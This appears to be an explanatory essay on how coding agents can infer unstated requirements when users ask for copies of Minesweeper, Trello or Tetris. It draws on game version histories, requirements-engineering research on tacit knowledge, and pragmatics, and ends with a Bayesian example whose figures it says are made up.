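# Recovering unstated requirements when a user asks for a copy of a familiar game or app

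## A request for Minesweeper and what it leaves unsaid

People often ask an AI model for software by naming a familiar program, such as Minesweeper or the project-planning app Trello. The named program, which the user offers as an example of what they want, is the *reference artifact*. A request that describes the wanted product mainly by naming such a program is a *reference request*. The model that handles the request is usually a *coding agent*, an AI model that uses tools to write, run and revise software over many steps.

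A reference request may be three words long, but the finished program must still do something definite at every click. Much of what it should do is therefore a *tacit requirement*, something the user needs or expects of the product but has not said. Tacit requirements differ in kind, and some are much easier to guess than others. When the agent does not ask about an unstated detail, the choice it makes is a *default*. Some defaults meet a tacit requirement, some miss one, and many settle details the user never had a view on. *Fidelity* is how closely the copy matches the original, by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a copy can look exactly like the original and play differently.

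"Make me Minesweeper" is a convenient example because the game is small and its players have documented it in detail, including its bugs.

### What the builder has to settle

The player faces a grid of covered squares, some with mines under them. Opening a square with a mine loses the game. Opening any other square shows how many of the eight squares around it have mines, and the player can flag a square they think has a mine. Robert Donner and Curt Johnson wrote the Windows version at Microsoft, which first sold it in October 1990 and included it with Windows from 1992.

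Anyone who has played the game could supply that much, and it does not settle how a player wins. Microsoft's Windows 95 help file, *To play Minesweeper*, gives the object of the game as finding all the mines without uncovering any. But according to MinesweeperWiki's *Windows Minesweeper*, a detailed history compiled by the game's competitive community, the game ends when every safe square is open, even if the player has flagged no mines. A builder who followed the help file could easily write a game that players win by flagging. Some fast players never flag, so they could not finish such a game.

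Several other details depend on which Windows the user remembers:

| Windows version | Beginner board | First click of a new game | Timer at the start | Restarting a lost board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment Pack, 3.1, 95, 98, ME | 8×8, 10 mines | Never a mine | Often skips a second | No |
| 2000, XP | 9×9, 10 mines | Never a mine | No skip | No |
| Vista, 7 | 9×9, 10 mines | Always opens an empty area | No skip | Yes |

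The other two standard boards did not change after the first release: Intermediate is 16×16 with 40 mines and Expert is 16×30 with 99. (A version that Donner shared with friends in July 1990 had a square Expert board, 24×24.) The small change to Beginner lowered the share of mined squares from about 16% to 12% and made the level much easier. The cheats page at minesweeper.info dates the change to Windows XP, but MinesweeperWiki dates it to Windows 2000 and lists only a new icon and a new help file for XP. The wiki goes through the versions one at a time, so its date is probably right.

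Human programmers get these details wrong too. Wine, a program that runs Windows software on other operating systems, comes with its own Minesweeper, *winemine*. In June 2008, Smith (2008) patched it to correct differences from the original. One patch enlarged the Beginner board from 8×8 to 9×9, and Smith's reason was that Windows uses the larger size. That was true of Windows XP, but the 8×8 board had been a correct copy of the one in Windows 98.

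Another patch concerned the first click, which could hit a mine in Wine's game. Smith changed the program to lay the mines only after the first click, anywhere except the chosen square. Microsoft's game also guaranteed a safe first click, but by a different method, which *one click bug* (Moore, 2020) describes from Windows source code that leaked in 2004. The mines are already in place, and if the first click lands on one, the program moves that mine to the first free square counting from the top left corner. A player couldn't tell the two methods apart in a single game, but over many games the boards differ. With 10 mines placed at random on an 8×8 grid and a first click somewhere other than the top left square, that square is mined in about 29% of games by Microsoft's method and about 16% by Wine's. Microsoft's code also failed to check whether the first click had won, so in about 1 in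 800,000 games, by Moore's estimate, the clock kept running after the player had solved the board.

Vista's guarantee is stronger, because an empty area needs a clear square whose neighbours are also clear. The guarantee has an exception in Windows 7. Leonhard explains in *Game cheats for Minesweeper in Windows 7* that restarting the same board leaves the mines where they were, so the first click can hit one.

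When a player opens a square with no mines around it, the square shows no number and the program opens all its neighbours. The program does the same for any neighbour that is also blank, until numbers border the whole region. It has to include diagonal neighbours. A version that spreads in only four directions would look right on most boards but leave covered some safe squares that the original opens.

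A request for Minesweeper leaves open when the clock starts. The instruction in Microsoft's help file, "click any square on the playing field to start the timer", does not settle whether a right-click to plant a flag counts. Wine's programmers had let it count, but Smith checked by hand against Windows XP and found that only opening a square starts the game, so a player can plant flags before the clock runs.

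The mine counter shows the number of mines minus the number of flags placed, whether or not the flags are correct. *Minesweeper* (2019), a reverse-engineering tutorial, notes this from a few games played before any code was examined. On a Beginner board the counter starts at 10 and drops by one for each flag, so an eleventh flag takes it to −1. A builder who assumes it counts the mines left might stop it at zero, which is harmless. A counter that dropped only for correct flags would be worse, because the player could test any square by flagging it and watching the display. The counter also has to show its number before play begins. Wine's version kept it dark until the first click, and Smith removed the lines responsible, remarking that they hid useful information.

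The last item is *chording*. When a player has flagged as many squares around a number as the number requires, pressing both mouse buttons on it opens all the remaining neighbours at once. If a flag is in the wrong place, this opens a mine and ends the game. Every Windows release has had chording, and Vista added a double-click for it. Casual players may not know the shortcut, but for practised players it is most of the reason to use flags. MinesweeperWiki calls opening more squares by chording "the only good reason to flag". A phone has no second mouse button and the original has no touch gesture to copy, so a builder who wants chording on a touchscreen must invent one.

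### Four agents and one missing feature

In December 2025 the technology site Ars Technica gave four coding agents the same request for a web version of Minesweeper that copied the Windows game, with sound effects, touchscreen support and a "fun" twist of the agent's own. The testers scored the result of each agent's first run. OpenAI's Codex scored 9 out of 10, Anthropic's Claude Code 7, Mistral Vibe 4 and Google's Gemini CLI 0, according to Tom's Hardware's *Turns out, AI can actually build competent Minesweeper clones*.

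Only Codex had included chording. Claude Code built what Tom's Hardware thought was the best-looking and best-feeling version, in under five minutes, with custom graphics and a button for flagging on a phone. It included every extra the prompt asked for, but the tester called the lack of chording "unacceptable", and the game would have scored higher with chording. Mistral's agent lost points for the same omission, but it had also left out the sound effects and the twist that the prompt requested, and had added a "Custom" button that did nothing. Gemini's game had buttons but no tiles, so it shows nothing about tacit requirements.

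The testers had good reason to mark the agents down over chording, even though the prompt never named it. The prompt asked for a copy of the Windows game, which has had chording since 1990. Still, a casual player could have used Claude Code's version for years without missing anything, and might well have ranked it first. The mark reflects what this tester expected of Minesweeper, and the agents had no description of the tester.

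The test is weak evidence about coding agents in general. Each agent ran only once, which isn't enough to distinguish one that never includes chording from one that includes it half the time, and the scores are a few people's impressions. The models Codex and Claude Code used, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, have also since been superseded, and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 models even though Gemini 3 already existed.

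Newer collections of one-shot games so far offer little evidence on whether the strongest current models include chording unprompted. Rašić, in *Vibecode Benchmarks*, gives models fixed prompts for five games, with no follow-up, and posts the results for anyone to play. The Minesweeper prompt asks for a "beautiful and fully functional Minesweeper clone" in a single file and describes no rules. Six models from 2025 have entries. The only two from 2026 are compressed versions of small open models, and one of their games needed its syntax errors fixed by hand. Rašić has instead asked the recent flagships, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, for a strategy game, a flight simulator and a Minecraft-like game. The listing gives running times and costs for many entries but does not list their features.

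Rašić's prompt for a Minecraft clone names the game and then lists the parts that matter: a first-person view, placing and destroying blocks, gathering resources, and fighting monsters. The prompt for a strategy game in the style of *WarCraft* or *StarCraft* also excludes some features, including sound, multiplayer and computer opponents. For Minesweeper, Rašić relied on the name alone to convey the requirements.

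### The instruction as partial evidence

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on what people actually want, and a reference request is a small, clear instance of it. The user wants a game they will recognise and enjoy, and the instruction is only partial evidence of that. An agent that follows only the words can satisfy each of them and still produce something the user rejects, as Claude Code did with its tester. Copying the original exactly can also fail, because a version that reproduced the bug in which the clock runs on after a win would be more faithful but please almost nobody. The agent has to infer the user's purpose from a name, a little context and whatever it knows about people who ask for such things. With Minesweeper, a wrong guess only mildly annoys the player, and the agent can check the facts about the original. The same inference is needed when an agent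 rebuilds a company's billing system from a one-line request, where a wrong default may go unnoticed until the invoices are out.

An agent can get the missing details from four places. The first is what the model learned about the game in training. Codex presumably got chording this way, since nobody had mentioned it.

The agent can also check the original game, if it can run it. Smith's patch notes describe a way to test whether the first click is protected, by repeatedly starting a custom board with as many mines as the game allows. Windows permits 64 mines on a 9×9 board, so an unprotected first click would be safe about one time in five, and five safe starts in a row would happen by chance only about once in 2,500 tries.

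The user can supply facts that aren't in memory or the original, such as whether they play on a phone or which version of Windows they grew up with. Each question takes some of the user's time and patience, so the agent has to be selective about what it asks.

Lastly, people's reactions to a first version can reveal unstated requirements. Users often cannot list what they expect of Minesweeper but will notice within a minute that something is missing. Donner relied on such reactions when he made the original. Early builds had a different goal, and he changed it to opening every safe square after watching a friend try the program. He added chording after watching another friend, a much faster player, click through the game.

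## Kinds of unstated requirement

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out what a program should do and writing it down. Typically an analyst questions a customer, and a coding agent and its user are in much the same position. Requirements engineers call what the customer knows but does not pass on *tacit knowledge*.

### Why people leave things out

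The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for instance, can keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how.

Much knowledge goes unsaid for more ordinary reasons. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, followed physicists who were trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported extremely long times that no Western laboratory could match. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that a group in Glasgow succeeded in the summer of 1999, during the second week-long visit by a physicist from Moscow who worked beside them.

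Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that such a visit can pass on. *Concealed* knowledge is a trick of the trade that someone keeps back, or that a journal has no room to print. With *mismatched salience*, the two sides focus on different things, so one doesn't realise what the other needs to hear and the other doesn't know what to ask. *Ostensive* knowledge has to be pointed out or demonstrated because words and diagrams fail to convey it. *Unrecognized* knowledge is a way of doing things whose importance the person has not noticed. *Uncognized* knowledge is something people can do without knowing how, such as forming a grammatical sentence.

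Mismatched salience is probably the most common of these in software requests. A manager who wants a copy of Trello is thinking about the team's deadlines and would not think to tell the builder what happens to a card after someone drags it. Chording in Minesweeper may be closer to unrecognized knowledge, since a fast player does it without thinking of it as a feature.

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) later used a simpler division into three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but the person cannot describe. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of its language. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Most of what users leave out of a request for an app is presumably relational, so they could describe it if asked the right question.

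### Who knows what

In 2013 Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues proposed a scheme for sorting such knowledge in software projects. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi restate and build on it in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*. The scheme describes any single piece of information, such as a wish, a fact or a rule, by a few properties.

The order of cards in Trello can illustrate these kinds of requirement. A Trello board holds lists, and each list holds cards. Users can drag a card to any position in a list, and it stays there for everyone who uses the board. Suppose a team keeps its most urgent card at the top of each list, and its manager asks a coding agent for "a Trello clone".

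| Property | Meaning | Card order in this request |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It matters to the product | Yes, the team picks its next task by looking at the top card |
| Accessible to the customer | The customer can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding | Yes, the manager relies on it every day |
| Expressible | The customer can put it into words | Yes, in a sentence, but the three words of the request do not convey it |
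| Articulated | The customer has said it | No |
| Accessible to the analyst | The analyst can use it too | Not from the request alone |

If an agent building a Trello clone saved which list each card belonged to and sorted every list by date, the result would look like Trello in a screenshot. But when anyone reloaded the page, the team would lose the card order it had set to show its priorities.

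Gervasi and colleagues also sorted knowledge by who is aware of it. According to *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023), they took three categories from a 2002 press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, and added a fourth. Card order would be a *known known* if the manager had mentioned it and the agent had understood. It is a *known unknown* if the agent realises the team must have some rule for ordering cards but hasn't heard it yet. If the agent never considers order, the manager's knowledge is an *unknown known*, the category Gervasi and colleagues added and identified with tacit knowledge. An *unknown unknown* is something neither of them is aware of, such as what should happen when two people drop cards on the same spot at the same time.

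The manager leaves the requirement unstated in both the second and third cases. The cases differ in whether the agent thinks to ask about it, so an agent that knows more about planning boards faces fewer unknown knowns, even if the user says no more.

Ferrari and colleagues give a stricter definition of tacit knowledge that closely fits a reference request. The customer has some relevant information but cannot fully express it in the words they use. They say something connected with it instead, and the analyst does not get the information from what they say. Here the manager says "Trello", and the missing information is everything they expect a Trello board to do. Elsewhere, Ferrari and colleagues describe an unknown known as something the customer could in principle express. The two descriptions are compatible because the stricter definition concerns one particular utterance. The manager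 could easily state most of the hundreds of expected behaviours one at a time, but could not fit them all into three words.

### Four cases that look alike

Gaps in a request look the same to the agent whatever their cause. The cause matters because asking the user directly works well for some gaps and badly for others.

Some requirements are too obvious to state. The manager assumes that a card will still be where they left it tomorrow. They would confirm this at once if asked about it, but probably wouldn't mention it if asked to list the features they want. One of Ferrari's interviewees, an art historian, wanted software for attributing paintings and talked about archives of photographs. The analyst learned that many of the archives were on paper only after asking what file format the pictures were in. The historian had known this but thought it irrelevant.

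Other requirements are hard to put into words. A user may dislike how cards move in a copy but be able to say only that it feels sluggish or "off". Questions then tend to produce vague answers. One of Ferrari's customers wanted an app for repainting a room on screen, and asked for it to change the colour of the wall "taking light into account". After some discussion, this turned out to mean that the app should preserve the shading on the wall.

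Some questions have never occurred to the user, such as what should happen when two cards are dropped at once. If asked, the user may well make up an answer on the spot, and might give a different one after using the program for a week. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. For *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (2018), Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues held workshops with clinicians and neuroscientists to find out which changes in a person's computer use point to early dementia. The experts agreed on some signs, but the full model of causes that the project needed did not exist, and more skilful questioning would not have produced it.

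An ambiguous requirement differs from all of these because the user has stated it. Suppose the manager adds that members should be able to "remove" cards. Trello lets people archive a card, which they can undo, or delete it permanently, and "remove" could mean either. Ferrari and colleagues count a statement as ambiguous when the analyst misunderstands what the customer meant or can't make sense of it. An agent could spot the ambiguity by rereading the request, but it couldn't find a detail the request never mentions that way.

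### Features that earn no praise

If a user doesn't mention a feature, we learn little about how much they would mind losing it. Noriaki Kano, a Japanese specialist in quality management, and three colleagues addressed this in 1984 by sorting product features by how customers react to them. Their method is to ask customers how they would feel if the product had each feature and how they would feel if it did not.

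A feature is *attractive* if people would be pleased to have it but would not mind its absence. It is *one-dimensional* if they would be pleased by its presence and annoyed by its absence. Speed is a typical example, because any increase is an improvement. A feature is a *must-be* if people take its presence for granted and dislike its absence. For example, people expect a planning board to still have yesterday's cards on it. Another category covers features that people are indifferent to.

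Many details of a copy are must-be features because the user has named the original. Someone who asks for a Trello clone expects at least to be able to do whatever they routinely do in Trello, and getting those things right only meets that minimum. People also tend not to mention must-be features when asked what they want. These features are more likely to come up in response to Kano's second question, about how the user would feel if a feature were missing.

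A feature's category depends on the user. Chording was a must-be for the tester of the four Minesweeper games, but a casual player would be indifferent to it. An original's features therefore cannot be sorted once for all users. Users also state some must-bes outright. For example, a user who has lost work before may well begin by saying that the program must save it.

### Misunderstandings as clues

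Analysts usually look for unstated requirements by interviewing people. Ferrari and colleagues studied what happens when an analyst misunderstands a customer's spoken explanation of an idea. They simulated 34 interviews with 18 customers: 11 experts in fields such as medicine, art history and real-estate appraisal, and 7 software engineers. Each customer brought at least one idea for new software. Ferrari played the analyst every time, with no prepared questions and no diagrams. The team then used the notes and recordings to collect 232 fragments of speech that Ferrari had found ambiguous.

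Often the analyst understood the words but could not reconcile them with what he already believed about the project. One customer wanted an app that showed how long until the next bus and where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why the location mattered if the app gave the time, so he asked. The customer wanted to know whether traffic was delaying the bus, so they could choose another way to travel. This purpose had not come up before, and an analyst who simply added a map would have missed it.

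By the authors' count, 96% of the ambiguities with the experts and 91% of those with the software engineers revealed something unstated. With the experts this was mostly a fact about their field (61% of cases), and with the engineers it was mostly a requirement (59%). Both totals include discoveries that were also new to the customer (12% of cases with the experts and 16% with the engineers).

Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The authors classified their own interviews, using categories they had developed from the same material, and they advise against generalizing from the results. They also did not count how much unsaid knowledge came out through ordinary questions, so the percentages have no baseline.

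The sample also omits misunderstandings that nobody noticed, and one interview shows how easily these happen. A customer who wanted an automatic baby swing said it should be able to "change", because her daughter liked novelty. The analyst reasonably assumed she meant a change of speed. Much later she described a sequence of movements, "three in this direction, two in this direction", and he realised she had meant direction. If the conversation had ended sooner, he would have specified the wrong swing without knowing it. A coding agent that starts work after one message runs the same risk whenever it finds a sensible meaning for an ambiguous phrase.

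### Watching people work

Some knowledge may not come up in conversation. DNV, a company that inspects ships and certifies them for international waters, was replacing the program that its roughly 1,000 surveyors used. Its developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and every two or three months they tested parts of the new program with the same group by video call. Sporsem and colleagues interviewed nine developers, managers and surveyors, then spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers with them.

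In interviews, surveyors had described an orderly job, but on board they worked around loading, refuelling and safety checks, and recorded defects in the short breaks between them. Recording a defect in DNV's application required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. DNV had also added a chat function to keep the advice surveyors gave one another. Surveyors used it for simple matters but telephoned about difficult ones, so the most useful advice was never recorded.

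The closest parallel to a bad copy is a feature that DNV lost in an earlier replacement. The old checklists marked newly added items in red. The system that replaced them did not, so surveyors had to search through menus to find what was new. They attributed this to developers not understanding their work. The developers of the latest program knew that surveyors wanted it to be as similar as possible to the old one. But developers can't tell from a general wish for similarity that the red marks matter, just as they can't tell from a request for "a Trello clone" that the order of the cards matters.

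In the study, observation revealed things that workshops and user tests had missed. The researchers did not compare the resulting program with one built without observation, so the study does not show that the program was better. Asking surveyors what they did when the application annoyed them might also have revealed some of the discoveries, such as the awkward menus. Sutcliffe and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found no technique had an advantage over semi-structured interviews, though the evidence was limited.

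In *Requirements Elicitation*, a set of slides surveying the field, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) compare techniques by what each can uncover. For unknown knowns, they recommend open-ended interview questions, and they describe what observation finds as "serendipitous discovery". They see limited potential in workshops, which is roughly what happened at DNV, and in prototypes. Their comparison summarizes expert opinion and gives no measured success rates.

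### Telling a coding agent what you want

People who know exactly what they want can still have trouble conveying it. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation*, Sun, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people finished charts and written descriptions of them, and asked them to get an AI coding tool to reproduce the charts with different data. Half had real experience with D3, a programming library for charts, and half had little or none. Each person attempted one standard type of chart and one custom design, with about half an hour for each.

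Participants said interactions were the hardest thing to describe. One said the tool failed to understand an interaction even when he or she described it word by word. Nearly half switched at some point from text to something else, such as a hand-drawn sketch or an annotated screenshot. Another participant thought complex charts were harder to explain to the tool than to program by hand. Some also complained that the tools lacked common sense about details, which no prompt can cover completely.

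The participants could see the target, so they knew what they wanted but had trouble describing it. Several found the first prompt harder to write for the custom charts, which have no common name. A name conveys a good deal that people would struggle to describe, which helps explain why they make reference requests. However, the study is small, and every participant had or was studying for a postgraduate degree. The researchers also prevented participants from taking screenshots of the target, which an ordinary user could have sent to the tool.

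*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to fill such gaps poorly. People seldom write down what they leave unspoken, so little of it reaches the training data, and models answer less accurately on subjects that few training documents cover. This is an inference from other findings. It seems right for facts about one particular team, since no website records that this manager puts urgent cards at the top. It is less convincing for well-known programs, because enthusiasts have described features such as chording at length, even though an individual player may never mention them.

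### When the original is available

Analysts have long used existing software as a source of requirements. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, list current systems and their manuals as sources alongside users and experts. They consider current systems especially useful when a project will replace one. A coding agent usually cannot watch its user work, but it may be able to run the program the user named.

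That helps with each of the four cases. The agent can drag a card and reload the page to see whether the card stays where it was dropped. It can time an animation that the user could only describe as smooth. Trello already has some behavior for when two people drop cards on the same spot, even if neither the user nor the agent has thought about that case. When the user says "remove", the agent can see that Trello has both archiving and deletion and ask which one the user means.

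A developer cannot learn how people use the original just by running it. Someone who ran DNV's software without meeting a surveyor would have found a working chat function and a working form for recording defects, and would probably have copied both.

The agent still needs the user for that, but the interview can be reduced to a few *clarifying questions*, which are asked to settle an unstated or ambiguous requirement. Zowghi and Coulin point out that a free-ranging interview can miss whole topics, and a structured one works only if the interviewer knows the right questions. If the agent can run the original, it can get many of those questions from it. Having the original to run also makes Ferrari's kind of clue easier to catch. If the manager asks for a Trello clone "with the newest cards always on top", the request conflicts with letting people arrange cards by hand, and an agent that knows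 how Trello behaves has good reason to ask which they want.

The DNV study also suggests how to ask such questions. Surveyors generalised about their work in interviews, but on board they explained it in much more detail, starting from whatever had just happened. An agent could ask what the user did the last time they opened Trello, although the DNV researchers did not test whether asking about a remembered event works as well as asking about one while watching it.

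## Which version the user means, and for what purpose

An agent that plans to run the original before copying it has to know which version the user means. The editions of Minesweeper differ in a few details. Tetris has had more than 150 licensed versions, according to *The history of Tetris randomizers*, and some play so differently that a fan of one might dislike another. The agent also has to work out what the copy is for, because someone reliving their childhood and someone doing a programming exercise can send the same request.

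### What a name communicates

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation expect some cooperation from each other. His *maxim of quantity* tells speakers to say as much as the exchange requires and no more, and listeners draw conclusions by assuming that speakers follow it. If a customer orders "a coffee", the person behind the counter makes a hot one, since anyone who wanted it iced would have said so. Similarly, a user who asks for Tetris without mentioning the pieces presumably wants the usual seven shapes.

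What counts as usual depends on what the user and the agent can assume about each other. Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall examined this kind of assumption in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981). A speaker who relies on a fact needs the listener to know it, but also needs to know that the listener knows it, and the listener needs to know that too, and so on without end. Nobody checks all those steps, so Clark and Marshall proposed that people look for simpler evidence that they share something: both of them saw it, one of them mentioned it earlier, or they belong to a community in which everybody knows it. Linguists call this shared knowledge *common ground*. A reference request relies mostly on community. The user has never discussed Tetris with the agent but expects anyone who knows about games to know it.

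A program's name conveys a detail only if the user and the agent both know the same edition of the program. The detail also has to be one that people who use the program generally know about. And the user has to want the program as it ordinarily is, or be willing to mention how theirs should differ.

Some users barely know the program they name. Someone who has seen Trello once may say "Trello" to mean any board with cards on it. An agent probably knows far more about Trello than this user, so it could easily read too much into the name and spend effort on automation rules the user has never heard of.

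Other users know a different edition, and Clark and Marshall's best-known example shows how this can cause a misunderstanding. Ann and Bob both read in the early edition of a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, but only Ann sees it. When she asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy, he answers about *A Day at the Races*, and she may not be able to tell from his answer. Two people who learned Minesweeper on Windows 98 and Windows XP could misunderstand each other about "the Beginner board" in the same way.

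There are also details that hardly anyone could describe. SEN LLC's *Tetris in Vanilla JS*, a software company's account of building the game, warns that simple versions get the official rules wrong in ways players "feel without being able to name". A user cannot state a rule they have never noticed, but naming the game still helps because it identifies a program in which the agent can find the rule.

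### Four versions of Tetris

Alexey Pajitnov, a Soviet software engineer, wrote Tetris on an Electronika 60 computer in Moscow. The official date is 6 June 1984, but MobyGames suspects that someone invented that date to market a 25th anniversary, because a recovered copy has files from April 1985.

All the main versions of Tetris share the same basic rules. *Tetris is Hard with Just One Piece Type* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), which needed an exact definition of the game for a mathematical proof, states them in one paragraph. A piece made of four squares appears at the top of a grid and falls one row at a time. The player can move it sideways or down, or rotate it a quarter turn. When the piece comes to rest it *locks*, meaning it can no longer move. A full row disappears and everything above it moves down. The player loses when the pile gets too high.

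That paragraph was not enough for the proof by Brunner and colleagues, who had to choose one particular set of rules for turning pieces. They showed, for those rules only, that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player can clear a given board, even if every piece has the same shape (for any shape except the square). NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method is fast on large boards.

The versions that users are most likely to mean differ as follows:

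| Detail | Original, mid-1980s | NES, 1989 | Game Boy, 1989 | Modern official rules, from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grid | 10×20 | 10×20 | 10×18 | 10×20 |
| Order of pieces | Purely random | Draws again once after a repeat | Up to two redraws, by a faulty rule | One of each shape in every seven |
| Turning a piece into a wall | Refused | Refused | Refused | Tries up to four nearby positions |
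| Holding a piece for later | No | No | No | Yes |
| Delay before a resting piece locks | No figure recorded | Until the next downward step | Until the next downward step | Half a second, often extendable |
| Instant drop to the bottom | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Points for clearing rows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The order of pieces is hard to see but has a large effect. In the original Tetris, each piece has a one-in-seven chance (14%) of repeating the last. The NES game redraws once if the new piece matches the last. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* explains the game's machine code in enough detail to calculate that a repeat comes up about 4% of the time. Modern games deal from a "bag" that holds one of each shape and refill it when empty. A repeat can happen only where one bag ends and the next begins, so the rate falls to about 2%.

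The bag also limits how long a player waits for the straight I piece, the only one that can clear four rows at once. At most 12 other pieces can come between two I pieces. On the NES, waits of more than 30 pieces are common, according to *The history of Tetris randomizers*, and a long wait can ruin a high score. According to the same history, the bag is so predictable that a player can in principle play forever.

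In Game Boy Tetris, the programmers meant to make the same shape less likely to come up three times in a row. According to the player-maintained Hard Drop Tetris Wiki, the code compares the shapes' binary numbers in a way that makes some shapes less common than others. By the wiki's calculation, L pieces make up 10.7% of the total, and O, S and T pieces 16.1% each.

Versions of Tetris differ in how they handle rotation near a wall. If a T piece stands upright against the left wall with its stem pointing right, turning it in place would push part of it through the wall. The NES game doesn't allow the turn. Neither did the first PC version, which had the same rotation rules as Pajitnov's original and, according to TetrisWiki's *Tetris (IBM PC)*, could turn pieces only anticlockwise. A modern game follows the Super Rotation System, which has a fixed list of alternative positions for each turn.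 The first alternative here is one column to the right, which is free on an empty board, so the piece turns and fills the three columns next to the wall. Players call this a *wall kick*, and the Hard Drop Tetris Wiki dates it in this form to *Tetris Worlds* in 2001. Skilled players also use kicks to twist pieces into gaps they could not otherwise reach.

The lock delay matters when a player wants to slide a piece sideways after it lands. TetrisWiki's *Nintendo Rotation System* says games of the NES type generally have no lock delay. The machine code shows that the game has no separate timer, and the player can move a landed piece until it would have dropped another row. That allows 0.8 seconds at the slowest level and a sixtieth of a second at level 29. Modern games generally allow half a second at any speed. According to the Tetris Wiki on the Fandom site, many restart that half-second whenever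 the player moves or turns the piece. Some cap the restarts, usually at 15, and some have no cap, so a player can keep a piece from locking indefinitely. One reviewer wrote that the uncapped kind "actually breaks Tetris". A player who simply hesitates therefore has more time in the NES game than in a modern one on the first few levels, and much less on the later levels.

Holding lets the player put the falling piece aside and swap it back in later, once per piece. It is the most visible of these differences because it needs a button and a box on the screen.

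A builder cannot recreate the original Tetris by removing the newer features from a modern version. Pajitnov's version already had the instant drop, which Nintendo's two games lacked. Its scoring was also different. TetrisWiki's *Tetris (Electronika 60)* lists points for dropping each piece early, and the first PC version gave no points for clearing rows. Henk Rogers, who later co-founded The Tetris Company, says in lifeandtimes.games' *Soundbite* (2019) that he introduced the rewards for clearing one, two, three or four rows together to give players something to do in the slow early stages. Without these rewards, players have no reason to leave a gap at the side and wait for an I piece.

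The modern column describes a guideline that The Tetris Company, which licenses the game and pursues unlicensed copies, has required new titles to follow since 2001. Before then, as Sega Retro's *Sega rotation* explains, each company implemented the rules slightly differently. TetrisWiki's *Tetris Guideline* explains that the guideline is meant to let anyone pick up a new Tetris game and know how to play it. In Clark and Marshall's terms, the company was trying to create common ground. Even official games depart from the guideline. The Hard Drop Tetris Wiki's *Guideline compliant game differences* lists some with no hold, and the number of upcoming pieces displayed ranges from one to six.

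People also misremember which edition did what. In the same interview, Rogers recalls finding, just before Nintendo finished a version, that one piece came up twice as often as the others. He says the fix was to add a number to each random draw, increasing that number by one each time. The interviewer presents this as a story about the Game Boy. But the NES code does this, and the Hard Drop wiki's account of the Game Boy's code includes no such step, so Rogers may well have been remembering the NES game. A user who asks for "the Game Boy one" could make the same mistake.

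### The wording around the name

The words around the name partly indicate how much of the original the user wants. A user who asks for "a copy of Tetris" is asking for everything they would notice in the game. Where versions differ, the agent should pick one and follow it throughout, because no user will remember a game that combines the Game Boy's short grid with modern wall kicks.

A user who asks for "something like Tetris" is using the game as an example of a type. They may want falling pieces and vanishing rows, or perhaps only a puzzle that speeds up until the player loses. New shapes would be welcome, and the edition of Tetris hardly matters. The hard part is finding out how the new game should resemble Tetris, because the user has given only the name.

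The request "Tetris but with a hold button" is for the original plus one change. By the maxim of quantity, people seldom request a feature that the original already has, so this user is probably thinking of a version without holding. An agent that replied with a standard modern game would meet the literal request, since that game has a hold button, but it would also add wall kicks and the seven-piece bag, which the user never asked for.

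A user who asks for "a Trello for my company" is naming a job that people need to do, and may not care about copying Trello at all so long as the staff can plan their work. Most of Trello's features could go, but the new app has to keep the ones the team relies on, or the company will repeat DNV's mistake of losing the red marks from its surveyors' checklists. The request also brings requirements unrelated to the original, such as which employees may see which board.

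The same request can call for different details depending on the user's purpose. Suppose three people each ask for "a copy of Tetris". The first misses the game they had in 1989 and wants its look, music and pace. They will not notice a shortage of L pieces, but a hold box might make the copy feel less like the game they remember. The second is learning to program and needs code they can follow. SEN LLC's version has about 600 lines and 23 automated tests, and it keeps the rules separate from the drawing code, which would help a student but make no difference to a player. The third is practising for NES tournaments and needs exact timing. On the NES, which runs at about 60 frames a second, holding a direction moves the piece at once, again after 16 frames, and then every 6 frames. The Game Boy's figures are 23 and 9, so a copy that used them would teach this player the wrong timing.

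When the user wants to replace a tool, the important requirement may be moving their existing data, rather than a feature of the original. A company leaving Trello probably has several years of cards in it, and even a perfect copy would be useless until someone had moved them across.

### Putting probabilities on versions and purposes

The agent has to combine what it knows about users in general with whatever the prompt adds. Bayes' rule gives the method. For each pair of a version *v* and a purpose *p*,

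P(*v*, *p* | words) = P(words | *v*, *p*) × P(*v*, *p*) / P(words)

P(*v*, *p*) is the *prior*, the share of people making such requests who have that version and purpose in mind. P(words | *v*, *p*) is the *likelihood*, how often those people would phrase the request this way. Dividing by P(words), which is the same for every pair, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the user writes "make me Tetris, like on my old Game Boy". The figures below are made up and leave out rarer possibilities to keep the calculation short.

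| Version and purpose | Prior | Chance of adding "like on my old Game Boy" | Product | Probability after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern rules, coding exercise | 40% | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 2% |
| Modern rules, a game to play | 35% | 1% | 0.0035 | 14% |
| NES rules, nostalgia | 15% | 0.4% | 0.0006 | 2% |
| Game Boy rules, nostalgia | 10% | 20% | 0.0200 | 82% |

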